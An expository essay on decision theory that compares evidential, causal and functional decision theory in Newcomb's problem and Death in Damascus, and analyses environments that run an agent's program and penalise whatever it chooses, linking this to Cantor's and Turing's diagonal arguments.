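# Environments that simulate an agent and punish whatever it chooses

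## Predictors, decision theories and what counts as losing

Decision theory studies how an agent ought to choose when it does not know, or does not control, everything that affects the outcome. Most of its standard examples assume that the rest of the world does not depend on the agent's choice. Rain, for instance, is no more likely because someone left an umbrella at home. This assumption fails in a smaller family of problems, where part of the environment predicts the agent's choice and sets the payoffs accordingly. If the agent is a deterministic computer program, anyone with a copy can run it, see what it chooses, and arrange for that choice to turn out badly.

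Philosophers and logicians have used these environments to argue either that a particular theory of rational choice is wrong or that no theory can do well everywhere. Both arguments rely on the claim that some agent "loses", but the word has several meanings, and an agent can lose in one sense and not in another when the environment predicts its choice.

A *decision problem* is a set of available acts and a rule that determines the outcome. The rule may use a prediction of the agent's choice. A *decision procedure* is a specific program that takes a description of a decision problem and returns an act. A *decision theory* is a general rule for which acts are rational, and many different programs can implement the same theory. A *predictor* is a part of the environment that works out what some decision procedure will choose, for instance by running it. That procedure need not be the one used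 by the agent facing the problem.

A deterministic procedure selects exactly one act in a given situation, as Soares and Fallenstein (2014) point out in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, but ranking the acts requires saying what would have happened under the others. Decision theories differ mainly in how they determine what would have happened. Newcomb's problem is the standard case for telling the theories apart.

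### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb invented Newcomb's problem in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published it in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives the following version. An agent stands before two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes ("two-boxing") or box B alone ("one-boxing"). A predictor whose past predictions of this kind were right 99 per cent of the time has already made her prediction and left. She put the million in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would one-box. The agent knows all this and wants only money.

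| | Box B full (she predicted one-boxing) | Box B empty (she predicted two-boxing) |
|---|---|---|
| Take box B alone | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In either column, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more. Decision theorists say that two-boxing *dominates* one-boxing because it does better in every case. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) rewords the problem to make this clearer. The agent gets the opaque box no matter what and decides only whether to take the small sum as well. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook, *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, adds an argument that goes back to Nozick. A friend who has looked inside box B and wants the agent to do well would signal "take both" whether the box is empty or full, so the agent knows the advice without hearing it.

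The counterargument is that nearly everyone who took one box left with a million dollars, while nearly everyone who took both left with a thousand. Philosophers have argued over the problem for more than fifty years without reaching a consensus.

Some philosophers doubt that Newcomb's problem is coherent as a choice for a real person, because they cannot see how a rational agent could come to expect a predictor to be as accurate as the problem requires. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez challenged his opponents to fully describe one case in which an agent could. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) responds with a detailed account of how a predictor might reach significant accuracy. The doubt is much weaker when the agent is a program, since the predictor can run it.

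### What each theory compares

The three decision theories relevant here all rank acts by expected utility. They multiply the value of each possible outcome by a probability for that outcome, then add the results. They disagree about what to suppose when calculating those probabilities.

Under *evidential decision theory* (EDT), the agent chooses the act a that maximises

E[V | a]

which is the expected value of the outcome given the news that the agent does a. One-boxing is strong evidence that box B is full, so it scores 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Two-boxing is strong evidence that the box is empty, so it scores 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. An EDT agent takes one box. (Yudkowsky and Soares at one point print $999,000 for the one-boxing figure, evidently a slip.) The result does not depend on a nearly infallible predictor. With these prizes, one-boxing scores higher as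 soon as the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05 per cent.

Under *causal decision theory* (CDT), the agent maximises

E[V | do(a)]

The "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causal graphs. To evaluate do(a), one sets the act to a as if from outside, updates everything the act causes, and leaves everything else unchanged. The predictor filled the boxes before the act, so the act cannot change their contents. Let p be the probability that box B is full. One-boxing scores p × $1,000,000. Two-boxing scores p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000, which is $1,000 more. A CDT agent therefore takes both boxes, whatever the value of p. The predictor can follow the same reasoning, so the agent will usually find box B empty.

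*Functional decision theory* (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares propose as a replacement for both, keeps Pearl's operation and applies it to something else. The agent maximises

E[V | do(FDT(P, G) = a)]

Here P stands for the agent's probabilities, G for a graph of what depends on what, and FDT(P, G) for the output of the agent's own decision procedure on those inputs. The agent supposes that this procedure returns a everywhere anyone runs or predicts it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the situation to two working calculators, both adding 6288 and 1048. Neither affects the other, but nobody would imagine one showing a different sum while the other stayed the same. An accurate predictor's model of the agent is like the second calculator. If the procedure returns "one box", box B is full with probability 0.99, and the score is $990,000. If it returns "two boxes", the probability is 0.01 and the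 score is $11,000. These are the same scores as for EDT, and the FDT agent takes one box because that scores higher.

EDT and FDT agree partly because of the details of this problem. Suppose that smoking does not cause cancer, and that a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. An EDT agent, at least on the simple reading of the theory, avoids smoking because it is evidence of the lesion. A CDT agent smokes, because smoking does no harm. An FDT agent smokes too, because the lesion is not a prediction and so does not vary with what the agent's procedure returns. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that this old example is badly confused, partly because the agent has to be ignorant of its own desires. The example still shows that FDT distinguishes correlations that run through a prediction of the agent's choice from correlations that are merely statistical.

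That line requires reasoning from suppositions that are mathematically false. If a procedure returns "one box", supposing that it returns "two boxes" is like supposing that 6288 and 1048 don't add up to 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares have no general account of how to reason from such suppositions, and their formula works only once somebody supplies the graph G. Schwarz, who refereed the paper for a journal and later published his criticisms as *On Functional Decision Theory*, considers this a serious problem. In ordinary mathematics anything follows from a falsehood, so without some further rule one could equally conclude that box B would be full. Everyone agrees on what FDT is meant to recommend in Newcomb's problem, but the missing rule could matter a good deal in less familiar problems.

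*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) describes FDT as a successor to Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (TDT) and a generalisation of Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT). Both earlier theories treated a choice as fixing the output of an algorithm wherever it runs. UDT added that the agent should choose a complete plan mapping observations to acts before taking its observations into account.

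None of the three formulas is a complete program. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with Eve, an EDT agent. If Eve starts out certain that she will take both boxes, the probability of one-boxing is zero and E[V | one box] is undefined. On their reading, she drops that option and takes both boxes, but she would take one box if she had any doubt about her choice. Schwarz rejects this reading of EDT, and he may be right. Their disagreement shows that the formula leaves open how to handle the undefined case. Whoever writes the program has to settle this and any similar questions before a predictor can run it.

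### Three ways to lose

Suppose an agent has played and come away with less than somebody hoped. There are at least three complaints one might make.

An agent *loses on the act* if another act would have paid more with the prediction held fixed. By this standard, every one-boxer loses by exactly $1,000, whether box B is full or empty, and no two-boxer loses. Defenders of CDT object to one-boxing for this reason. In his 1981 paper *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, the philosopher David Lewis, a two-boxer himself, explained that two-boxers think the agent has no choice about getting the million, because it is either already in the box or not.

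An agent *loses on the policy* if the same agent would have earned more with a different policy, assuming the prediction changed with the policy. A policy is a plan that assigns an act to each thing the agent might observe. In the original problem there is nothing to observe, so the policy is just a choice of one box or two. The two-boxer loses on the policy because two-boxing earns $11,000 on average, while one-boxing would have earned $990,000, since the predictor would have predicted the change.

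These two complaints conflict most when both boxes are transparent. The predictor fills box B if and only if she predicts that the agent, on seeing two full boxes, would take only box B. An agent who sees two full boxes knows that taking both pays $1,001,000 and taking only box B pays $1,000,000, so CDT and EDT agents take both. An FDT agent takes only box B, because it evaluates the whole plan. If any agent who finds box B empty takes the $1,000 from box A, a plan to take only box B on seeing two full boxes is worth $990,010 on average, and a plan to take both is worth $11,000.

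Schwarz finds the FDT agent's choice absurd. He says that taking both boxes is plainly better for anyone actually facing two full ones. He allows that one could instead judge the choice by asking what disposition an engineer should build into an agent so that it earns the most over its lifetime. He adds that the answer would depend on the agent's environment, because one that punished agents for following FDT would give the engineer a reason not to build one.

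The complaint in Lewis's title is about *losing by comparison*, which an agent does if another agent in the same set-up got more. Two-boxers mostly leave with $1,000, while one-boxers mostly leave with $1,000,000. Many defenders of EDT take this as strong evidence against CDT. But the set-up was not quite the same for everyone, because the rules were the same and the contents of the boxes were different. Schwarz's textbook compares one-boxers with people who fly business class, who are richer than people in economy, but not because they fly business class. On this view, the one-boxer took $1,000,000 when $1,001,000 was available, and the two-boxer took $1,000 when the alternative was nothing.

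Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, draws the same contrast in general terms, between doing well because of one's opportunities and doing well because of one's decisions. Gallow, in *Riches and Rationality*, has an imaginary two-boxer conclude that the mark of a rational chooser is long-run wealth creation, not long-run wealth. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor responds only to the predicted act, so any agent can have the full box by predictably taking only that box, which is why they call the problem fair. I see no neutral way to settle this from the payoffs alone.

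 *Richness and rationality*, by Adam Bales, reaches a similar verdict: the comparison of winnings leaves the dispute over CDT where it was.

For the two most common results in the original problem, the complaints sort out as follows.

| | One-boxer who finds $1,000,000 | Two-boxer who finds box B empty |
|---|---|---|
| On the act | Loses: both boxes together held $1,001,000 | Does not lose: box B alone held $0 |
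| On the policy | Does not lose: two-boxing averages $11,000, one-boxing $990,000 | Loses: one-boxing averages $990,000, two-boxing $11,000 |
| By comparison with a typical player of the other kind | Does not lose: the other player got $1,000 | Loses: the other player got $1,000,000 |

The bottom two rows agree here, but they can differ. If the predictor is perfect and every player two-boxes, each leaves with $1,000, so nobody loses by comparison, but they all lose on the policy. The reverse happens to the one in a hundred one-boxers whom the 99 per cent predictor misjudges. She leaves with nothing, while a two-boxer it predicts correctly leaves with $1,000. She loses by comparison, although no other policy would have given her a better average.

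In a variant of Newcomb's problem, the predictor works out which act a procedure will return and penalises exactly that act. If some other act carries no penalty, the procedure loses on the act almost by construction. Whether it also loses on the policy depends on what the predictor would have done if the procedure had returned something else, and whether it loses by comparison depends on whose procedure the predictor runs when another agent faces the problem.

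## The basic construction: run the agent's program, then penalise its output

The construction needs two acts, such as pressing a left or right button, and two payoffs, 1 and 0. Someone writes a full description of the problem, including the payoff rules. A predictor runs a decision procedure on that description and records which button the procedure returns. The environment sets the payoff for that button to 0 and for the other to 1. The player then receives the same description, without the prediction, and presses a button.

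| | Predictor's run returned left | Predictor's run returned right |
|---|---|---|
| Player presses left | 0 | 1 |
| Player presses right | 1 | 0 |

These rules do not settle whose procedure the predictor runs. In form A it runs the program of whoever is playing:

```
form_A(player):
    predicted = player(description_A)
    act       = player(description_A)
    if act == predicted: pay 0
    else:                pay 1
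```

In form B it runs one fixed program, D, whoever is playing:

```
form_B(player):
    predicted = D(description_B)
    act       = player(description_B)
    if act == predicted: pay 0
    else:                pay 1
```

Form A is a problem every agent loses, and form B is a problem tailored to D. An observer watching D play cannot tell which problem it faces, because D earns 0 in both. The difference appears only when a different program plays.

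### Why D loses form B and a one-line rival wins

Suppose that D returns left when it receives description_B. (If it returns right, exchange the buttons in what follows.) The predictor runs D and gets left, so left pays 0 and right pays 1. When D plays, it receives description_B again. A deterministic program returns the same output for the same input, so D presses left and earns 0. Now let this program play instead:

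```
return right
```

The rival ignores the description. The predictor still runs D and gets the output "left", so the rival earns 1, the maximum.

The proof doesn't depend on how well D reasons. D could be a careful implementation of CDT, EDT or FDT, or a program that always presses left. The rival doesn't win by reasoning better either, since it does no reasoning, and it gets 0 in the problem tailored to "return right". If there are n buttons instead of two, D's button gives 0 and the other n − 1 give 1, so a player who picks at random beats D with probability (n − 1)/n.

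The one-line rival wins because its author happened to write the right constant. A second rival, R, works out which button to press. It finds D's text in the description, runs D on that description, and presses the button that D did not return. The same method earns R 1 in the problem tailored to any other program, provided that program halts when run on the problem's description.

In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) use form B to prove a theorem about agents that act and collect rewards forever. An agent follows a policy π, which chooses each act based on everything that has happened so far. For any computable π, they define an environment that gives a reward of 1 at each step if the agent's act differs from the one π would choose after that history, and 0 otherwise. This environment is computable because π is. In it, π earns 0 at every step, while the best policy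 earns 1. It follows that no computable policy gets close to the best possible reward in every computable environment, even on average in the long run. Lattimore and Hutter remark that the result contains no real new ideas, because people already knew how to hand-craft an environment against a computable policy.

### Why nobody wins form A

Any deterministic player P earns 0 in form A. The predictor runs P on description_A and P then plays on description_A, so the two outputs match. P could reach a cell worth 1 in the table only if its program returned two different outputs for the same input.

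If P pressed left, the reward of 1 was under right at that moment. But a player that was going to press right would have found the 1 under left. So every player of form A loses on the act, and no player loses on the policy or by comparison. No deterministic player ever collects the reward that P missed, so P loses only in a weak sense.

D's loss is more substantial in form B because other players actually collect the 1. D loses when judged by its act and when compared with those players. Whether it also loses when judged by its policy depends on what we suppose changes. If D's owner installs a different program while the predictor keeps running the old one, the owner earns 1. If we instead suppose that D itself returns the other button, it also does so in the predictor's run, and the payoff is still 0. An agent following FDT reasons from the second supposition.

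### The likeness to Cantor and Turing

D1, D2, D3 and so on are all the programs that always halt, and B1, B2, B3 and so on are the problems tailored to them. The table shows what the first three programs might press in the first three problems. Its last row shows the act that yields a reward of 1 in each problem.

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | left | right | left |
| D2 | left | left | right |
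| D3 | right | right | right |
| Act that pays 1 | right | right | left |

The last row is the diagonal with each entry reversed. It differs from D1's row in the first column, from D2's row in the second, and from the row of any program Dk in column k. So no program on the list presses the winning button in every tailored problem. Georg Cantor used the same table, with digits in place of buttons, to prove that no list contains every real number.

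R does not always halt, so it is not on the list and is not a counterexample. It works out the winning button for any halting program it is given, but in the problem tailored to R, it would have to run R on the same description, and that run would start another, without end.

Alan Turing's halting problem is to find a program that determines, for any program and any input, whether the run will ever end. *Undecidability everywhere?* proves that no such program exists by supposing that one does, called PREDICT. A second program, A, takes the text of any program and uses PREDICT to check whether that program halts when given its own text. A then does the opposite, entering an infinite loop if the answer is that the program halts (as in *Physical unknowables*) and halting otherwise. When A is given its own text, it halts exactly when PREDICT's answer is that it does not, so PREDICT is wrong about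 A, which contradicts the assumption.

In Turing's proof, the program being predicted does the opposite of the prediction, whereas in forms A and B the environment rewards whatever the program does not do. Turing's proof shows that a certain program cannot exist. D does exist, but its reward is 0.

### What the construction takes for granted

The proofs above rely on five assumptions.

- The procedure is deterministic. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, spells this out: an identical problem at a different place or time gets the same output. A player that can toss a fair coin unseen by the predictor earns 1 half the time in either form. Random-looking digits from a formula do not help if the predictor can run the formula too.

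- The procedure halts. If D runs for ever on description_B, the predictor never gets a prediction and the rule has nothing to penalise. D does not gain much from this, since it never presses a button either. Nor can the designer of the environment screen for such programs in general, because that would mean solving the halting problem. Lattimore and Hutter build the assumption into their definitions: a policy is a function that assigns an act to every history, so a program that computes it always returns something.

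- The predictor can read the program. Form B meets this condition automatically, because D's text is part of the environment. For every program there is a problem that defeats it, whether or not anyone knows which problem that is. Form A asks for more, since the predictor must obtain the program of whoever turns up. If a policy is not computable, neither form is available as a program, and Lattimore and Hutter note that their argument generally fails for such policies for this reason. With human players, getting the information is the main difficulty. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), an essay on free will and physics, sets computational obstacles to prediction aside and concentrates on whether one person could physically gather enough information about another.

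- The predictor has time to run the program. A result in complexity theory, the Time Hierarchy Theorem, suggests that predicting an agent may take as much computation as the agent itself uses. A little more is enough, though. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* mentions a program that takes n^2.0001 steps and can simulate any program that takes n^2 steps, where n is the length of the input. An environment with slightly more time than its players can therefore run any of them. If it has less, it must sometimes guess.

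- The simulated procedure receives the real problem description. Suppose the predictor's copy of the description carries the label "simulation" and the player's copy does not. A program that presses left when it sees the label and right when it does not will earn 1, even in form A. The same can happen without any label if the predictor runs the program on a similar problem, such as the ordinary Newcomb problem, and hopes that the answer carries over.

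Requiring identical descriptions creates a difficulty, because the real description has to specify what the predictor does, and the predictor runs a program on that same description.

### When the agent and the environment try to run each other

Suppose a player in form A runs the environment to find out which button gives the reward. The environment begins by running a copy of the player, which begins by running the environment, which runs the player again. Each run waits for the one inside it, so none ever returns. The predictor never gets a prediction, and no player presses a button. The same happens in form B if D runs form_B.

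*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) describes this regress in Matching Pennies, a game in which two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins it if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power and each other's source code. If each could work out the other's choice, no pair of choices would be stable, because whichever player was about to lose would switch. If each runs the other's code, both go into an infinite loop. The paper quotes the game theorist Ken Binmore's more general point that a universal machine can predict its opponents perfectly, but cannot do so and take part in the game at the same time.

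More powerful machines have the same difficulty predicting each other. Suppose a machine has an "oracle" that can tell whether any ordinary program halts. It can predict ordinary programs, but it cannot in general predict other machines with the same oracle. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems for agents that are part of the world they reason about, describes a hierarchy of such machines. Type B machines can answer questions about type A, and type C machines about types A and B, but no machine can answer them about its own type. Fallenstein and colleagues avoid this limit with an oracle that answers some questions at random, so they give up the assumption of determinism.

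Forms A and B do not need anything so exotic, because a program can refer to another program, or to itself, without running it. The oldest trick for this is the *quine*, a program that prints its own text. English has something similar:

Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction reproduces the instruction itself. The text contains a template and an order to copy the template twice, so it doesn't need to contain a complete copy of itself, which would have to contain another copy, and so on.

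The logician Stephen Kleene proved a general version, his second recursion theorem. Let f be any computable function of two inputs, the first of which is the text of a program. Then there is a program e such that, for every y,

e(y) = f(e, y)

A programmer may write a program as though it already had its own text, and the theorem guarantees a program that behaves that way. For form B, let f take a text x and a player, run both D and the player on x, and return a reward of 0 if the outputs match and 1 if they do not. The theorem then gives an environment e that runs both D and the player on e's own text. This text is the complete description_B, which is finite and can be written down without running anything. Fallenstein and colleagues use the same theorem to give two programs access to each other's source code.

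D can now read an exact account of its situation. If D responds by running e, the regress returns. If D instead reasons about the text for a limited time, for instance by searching for short proofs, as the agents in a version of this problem in modal logic do, it returns a button and form B goes through. D may even recognise its own text inside e and prove that whatever it returns will pay 0. It still has to return something. (Lattimore and Hutter never meet this difficulty, because their policies see only past acts, observations and rewards, and nobody hands them a description.)

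### Could an agent run its predictor and do the opposite?

Philosophers in the 1960s discussed the reverse of this construction, in which the agent wants to prove the predictor wrong. Michael Scriven's *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965) called such an agent *contrapredictive*. It cares more about surprising the predictor than about which of the available acts it chooses.

This agent can choose at random among n alternatives, which gives the predictor a 1 in n chance of being right. Scriven thought the agent could often do better by working out the prediction and then choosing something else. If u is the value of a surprise, this raises the agent's expected gain by u/n over choosing at random, because it removes the 1 in n chance of being predicted correctly.

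His proof assumes that the agent has all the predictor's data and can calculate what follows from them before it must choose. Suppose that the data imply a true prediction of the agent's choice. The agent can draw the same inference and chooses something else, which makes the prediction false and contradicts the supposition. Scriven concluded that the data imply either a false prediction or none at all. He added that the argument applies to computers, since contrariness is easy to program, and that determinism therefore does not make every system predictable even in principle. He compared the result to Gödel's incompleteness theorem. New knowledge makes new predictions possible, but at every stage there is some behaviour that nobody can predict.

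The predictor can't succeed by working out its prediction and then reversing it, as David Lewis and Jane Richardson pointed out in their reply to Scriven. However many times it reverses the prediction, if it ever settles on a final one, the agent duplicates that prediction and violates it.

Lewis and Richardson's own objection, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, concerns time. They call the two parties the predictor and the avoider. The predictor must have enough time to finish its calculation, because otherwise it may fail only for lack of computing power, and a better predictor might succeed. The avoider must also have enough time to finish duplicating that calculation in order to defy the prediction. But the time each needs depends on how much the other uses. Scriven tacitly assumed that both could be given enough time to finish. Lewis and Richardson call this assumption the Compatibility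 Premise and find no reason to accept it.

The simplest case shows why the premise is doubtful. Let the predictor work by running the avoider, and let the avoider work by running the predictor and then reversing the answer. If the predictor takes p steps and the avoider takes a steps, then

p ≥ a and a ≥ p + 1

and no finite numbers satisfy both conditions. A predictor with a clever shortcut fares no better. If the avoider has time to duplicate the shortcut, it does the opposite and the shortcut gave the wrong answer. If the avoider lacks the time, the predictor can be right.

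Lewis and Richardson trace the mistake to an ambiguity in the claim that the predictor and the avoider can both do enough calculation. For any given avoider, some predictor can do enough, and for any given predictor, some avoider can. Both claims are harmless, and neither implies that the two can do enough against each other. Scriven wanted a single avoider whom no possible predictor could predict, and he needed the Compatibility Premise to get one.

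Scriven could try to do without the Compatibility Premise by giving the avoider as much time as it needs, so that it never has to choose until it has either duplicated the prediction or found out that the predictor cannot finish. Lewis and Richardson accept that nobody could predict this avoider. But if an avoider can have unlimited time, so can a predictor, and when the two meet, neither ever stops unless the Compatibility Premise is true. The proposal therefore requires endless calculation, which they do not accept as possible even in principle.

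Their reply applies only when the avoider has to calculate the prediction for itself. If the predictor announces its prediction in advance, the avoider can simply do the opposite, however much computing power the predictor has. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* points out that a predictor can prevent this by putting the prediction in a sealed envelope, or by publishing it in encrypted form and releasing the key afterwards. In forms A and B, the prediction stays sealed until the player has acted.

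A player who tries Scriven's strategy in form A has to run a predictor that is running the player. This is the regress again, and here the two requirements conflict. If the predictor has no time limit, any player that ever presses a button earns 0. Suppose instead that the predictor runs the player for at most k steps and predicts left if the player has not answered by then. A player that knows this rule can count to k + 1, press right and earn 1. If the player always stops at the same count, a predictor with a larger k will predict its choice correctly. If the player reads k from the description each time, it outlasts every predictor that has a limit, as the unlimited avoider does. A predictor with no limit has no k to read, and a player that tried to outwait it would never press a button.

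In form B, the two requirements are compatible for everyone except D. If D takes t steps, the predictor needs roughly t steps to run it, and the rival R needs roughly t steps plus a few more to reverse the answer. The predictor and R can both finish because neither D nor the predictor waits for R. D cannot use R's method, because it would have to complete its own t steps and then take at least one more, while still finishing in t. R's success does not support Scriven's thesis, however, because the predictor in form B forecasts only what D will do.

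## Death in Damascus: a predictor that punishes every choice

The best-known problem that every agent loses is a story version of form A. *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (Gibbard and Harper, 1978), which introduced CDT, used it. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, recovers, and says he is coming for the man tomorrow. That night the man buys a camel and rides to Aleppo. The next day Death knocks on his door there and explains that he was surprised to see the man in Damascus because he knew their appointment was in Aleppo. The tale is much older than its use in philosophy. *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (Armendt, 2019) mentions Somerset Maugham's play *Sheppey* and versions from the ninth century.

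To turn the tale into a decision problem, Gibbard and Harper had Death work from an appointment book. Its entries are based on highly reliable predictions and written weeks in advance. A person dies if and only if the book names the city he is in on the appointed day. The man knows that he has an entry for tomorrow but not which city it names. He regards being in either city as strong evidence that the book names that city.

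In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the world is deterministic and the prediction is perfect. The agent values survival at $1,000,000. Fleeing to Aleppo costs $1,000, because most people would rather spend their last night with their loved ones than travelling by camel.

| | Book names Damascus | Book names Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Flee to Aleppo | $999,000 | −$1,000 |

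Since Death never errs, the agent always ends up in the top left cell or the bottom right one.

### Why EDT and FDT agents stay

An EDT agent asks what each act would be evidence of. Staying is conclusive evidence that the book names Damascus, and fleeing is conclusive evidence that it names Aleppo, so

E[V | stay] = $0

E[V | flee] = −$1,000

and the agent stays. *Death in Damascus*, an article on the Alignment Forum, puts it in terms of comfort: the EDT agent counts itself doomed in either city and picks the more pleasant last day. (As with Eve in Newcomb's problem, the calculation needs the agent to give each act some probability.)

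An FDT agent gets the same two numbers by considering each output its decision procedure could return. If the procedure returns "stay", the book lists Damascus, and if it returns "flee", the book lists Aleppo. Death is waiting either way, so the agent gains nothing by spending $1,000 on a camel to flee.

The story doesn't say how Death chooses whom to warn, which could matter to an updateless agent. Death cannot warn everyone whose death is near regardless of how they would react. Someone might be due to die if he stays in Damascus but would go to Aleppo if warned, and would not die there. If the warning depends on what the agent would do after hearing it, the agent's plan affects whether it is warned as well as which city is named. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this complication by stipulating that Death will be wherever the agent goes.

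### Why a CDT agent cannot settle

A CDT agent holds the book fixed while comparing the acts. Let q be the agent's probability that the book names Damascus. Then

U(stay) = (1 − q) × $1,000,000

U(flee) = q × $1,000,000 − $1,000

where U is expected utility by causal reasoning. Fleeing scores higher whenever q is above 0.5005, and staying scores higher whenever q is below it.

Because q depends on what the agent expects to do, becoming more confident of an act lowers that act's score. Suppose the agent starts out 60 per cent confident of staying. Death predicts perfectly, so q is also 0.6, staying scores $400,000 and fleeing scores $599,000. The agent therefore leans towards Aleppo. Once it is 90 per cent confident of fleeing, q has fallen to 0.1, staying scores $900,000 and fleeing scores $99,000, so the agent leans back towards Damascus. In Newcomb's problem, a change in confidence doesn't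 affect which act scores higher, because two-boxing stays $1,000 ahead whatever the agent believes about the box.

Neither act is *ratifiable*, meaning that neither still looks best by causal reasoning once the agent is sure of choosing it. An agent sure of staying has q = 1 and would rather flee, and an agent sure of fleeing has q = 0 and would rather stay. Both acts can also fail this test when Death predicts imperfectly. If he is right with probability r whichever act he is predicting, an agent sure of staying has q = r and prefers to flee if r exceeds 0.5005, and at any such r an agent sure of fleeing prefers to stay.

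Yudkowsky and Soares see four ways for their CDT agent, Carl, to get out of the loop. He can believe that he has chosen Damascus even as he rides to Aleppo. He can keep revising his beliefs until Death comes for him, or stop after some number of rounds and act on his beliefs at that point. Or he can reach beliefs that no longer favor either city.

### Joyce's resting point

Joyce (2012) defends the last of these options in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*. The option rests on a principle that Joyce calls Full Information, which *Making equilibrium CDT into FDT in one+ easy step* quotes. Under this principle, an agent should act on its present assessment of the options only if that assessment uses all the freely available evidence about what the acts are likely to cause. The agent's leaning towards Aleppo is such evidence, because it bears on where Death will be. So the agent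 should feed the result of the first calculation back into its beliefs before acting, and recalculate until the result stops changing them.

It stops when the two acts score the same:

(1 − q) × $1,000,000 = q × $1,000,000 − $1,000

which gives q = 1,001,000 / 2,000,000 = 0.5005. Because the prediction is perfect, the agent's probability of staying must equal q. Carl therefore comes to rest 50.05 per cent confident of staying and 49.95 per cent confident of fleeing, and each act scores $499,500. The slight tilt towards Damascus makes Death a little likelier to be there, by exactly enough to cancel the saving on the camel.

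Whether deliberation reaches this point depends on how far each calculation moves the agent's beliefs. Armendt describes a family of rules from the philosopher Brian Skyrms, under which the agent raises its probability of doing an act only if that act looks better than what it currently expects. In Death in Damascus, if the agent adjusts its probabilities continuously under such a rule, they converge without swinging back and forth. They may swing if it adjusts them in discrete steps, but they still converge if the steps shrink suitably over time.

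At the resting point the agent still has to go somewhere, but its reasons do not favour either city, so something other than further deliberation has to break the tie. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, Carl uses pseudorandom numbers that he cannot predict, and goes to Aleppo 49.95 per cent of the time. Death can predict the numbers, so Carl dies in either city. Carl can also foresee that he will wish he had gone to the other one. Joyce accepts this, and holds that an agent can rationally choose an act it knows it will regret, provided that its beliefs reflected all its evidence when it chose.

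### The million and the thousand

Every agent loses the $1,000,000, whatever theory it follows, so the agents' results differ only in how often they pay the $1,000 charge for travel. EDT and FDT agents never pay it, and Carl pays it 49.95 per cent of the time, for an average loss of $499.50. Gibbard and Harper's original has no charge for travel, so all agents do equally badly in it.

That is small beside a life, but the size comes from the numbers Yudkowsky and Soares picked. If survival is worth v and the journey costs c, with c less than v, the same derivation puts Carl's probability of fleeing at

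1/2 − c/(2v)

If v is $1,000,000 and the journey costs $500,000, he flees a quarter of the time and wastes $125,000 on average, the largest average loss possible in this version. An agent that stays put loses only the $1,000,000 it would have lost anyway.

A causal decision theorist can dispute that Carl's $1,000 was wasted. If we judge the act and hold the book fixed, the agent who stays also makes an expensive mistake, because Death was in Damascus and fleeing would have been worth $999,000. Gibbard and Harper concluded that whichever city the man picks will turn out to have been the wrong one. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that this follows only if one imagines the choice changing while a perfect prediction of it stays the same, which they think is odd to imagine in an environment known to contain accurate predictors. If we judge the policy instead, only fleeing costs anything. The dispute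 over Carl's $1,000 is therefore the same as the dispute over Newcomb's problem, which involves the same amount.

Carl could save the money by always breaking the tie in favour of Damascus, but only if he does not know that he has this habit. At the resting point, CDT gives him no reason not to break the tie this way. But if he knows that he always does, he should be certain of staying, and then fleeing looks better by $999,000.

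### A coin that Death cannot predict

Yudkowsky and Soares regard the wasted $1,000 as the lesser of two faults. To show the other, they offer Carl a truly random coin for $1. If he tosses it to pick the city, Death has an even chance of waiting in the wrong one. Arif Ahmed had used a similar offer against CDT in his 2014 paper "Dicing with Death".

The expected value of tossing is half of U(stay) plus half of U(flee), less the dollar. Whatever q is, the two scores add up to $999,000, so the toss is worth $499,500 before the price and $499,499 after it. The better of the two plain acts must score at least the average of the pair, which is $499,500. By Carl's reckoning, then, at least one plain act always beats the coin, and he refuses it at any positive price. (Yudkowsky and Soares put the value of a toss at $500,500, which is the same figure if one counts the $1,000 as a bonus for staying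 and not as a cost of fleeing.)

Yet Carl knows that he will die without the coin and has a 50 per cent chance of living with it. He declines to buy it because he evaluates each option without the coin as though Death's location were unrelated to his choice. EDT and FDT agents value buying the coin at $499,499 and declining it at $0, so they pay the dollar and would pay nearly half a million.

This argument weighs more against CDT than the lost $1,000 does, but offering the coin means that Death in Damascus is no longer a problem every agent loses, because anyone who buys the coin can expect to escape half the time. Some philosophers had already considered random choice and excluded it for this reason. In the version without a travel charge, an even mixture of the two acts is ratifiable even though neither act is, and Armendt cites a 1985 paper by Paul Weirich in which Death would detect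 any such mixture and find the man wherever he was. Armendt warns against "solving" a decision problem by adding options to it, but Carl can't be defended on those grounds, because he turns down the added option.

### Causal decision theorists' replies

Several defenders of CDT say that critics stop the deliberation too early. Andy Egan had proposed other unstable cases as counterexamples to CDT, and Joyce replies that Egan makes agents commit themselves before they have processed all the available information. Armendt similarly replies that CDT's recommendation depends on the agent's beliefs at the time, so it is a mistake to hold the theory to that recommendation after the beliefs have changed. This answers the complaint that following CDT takes the man to Aleppo although he knows Death will be there, but it does not resolve the problem of the coin, which Carl refuses at every value of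 q, including the resting point.

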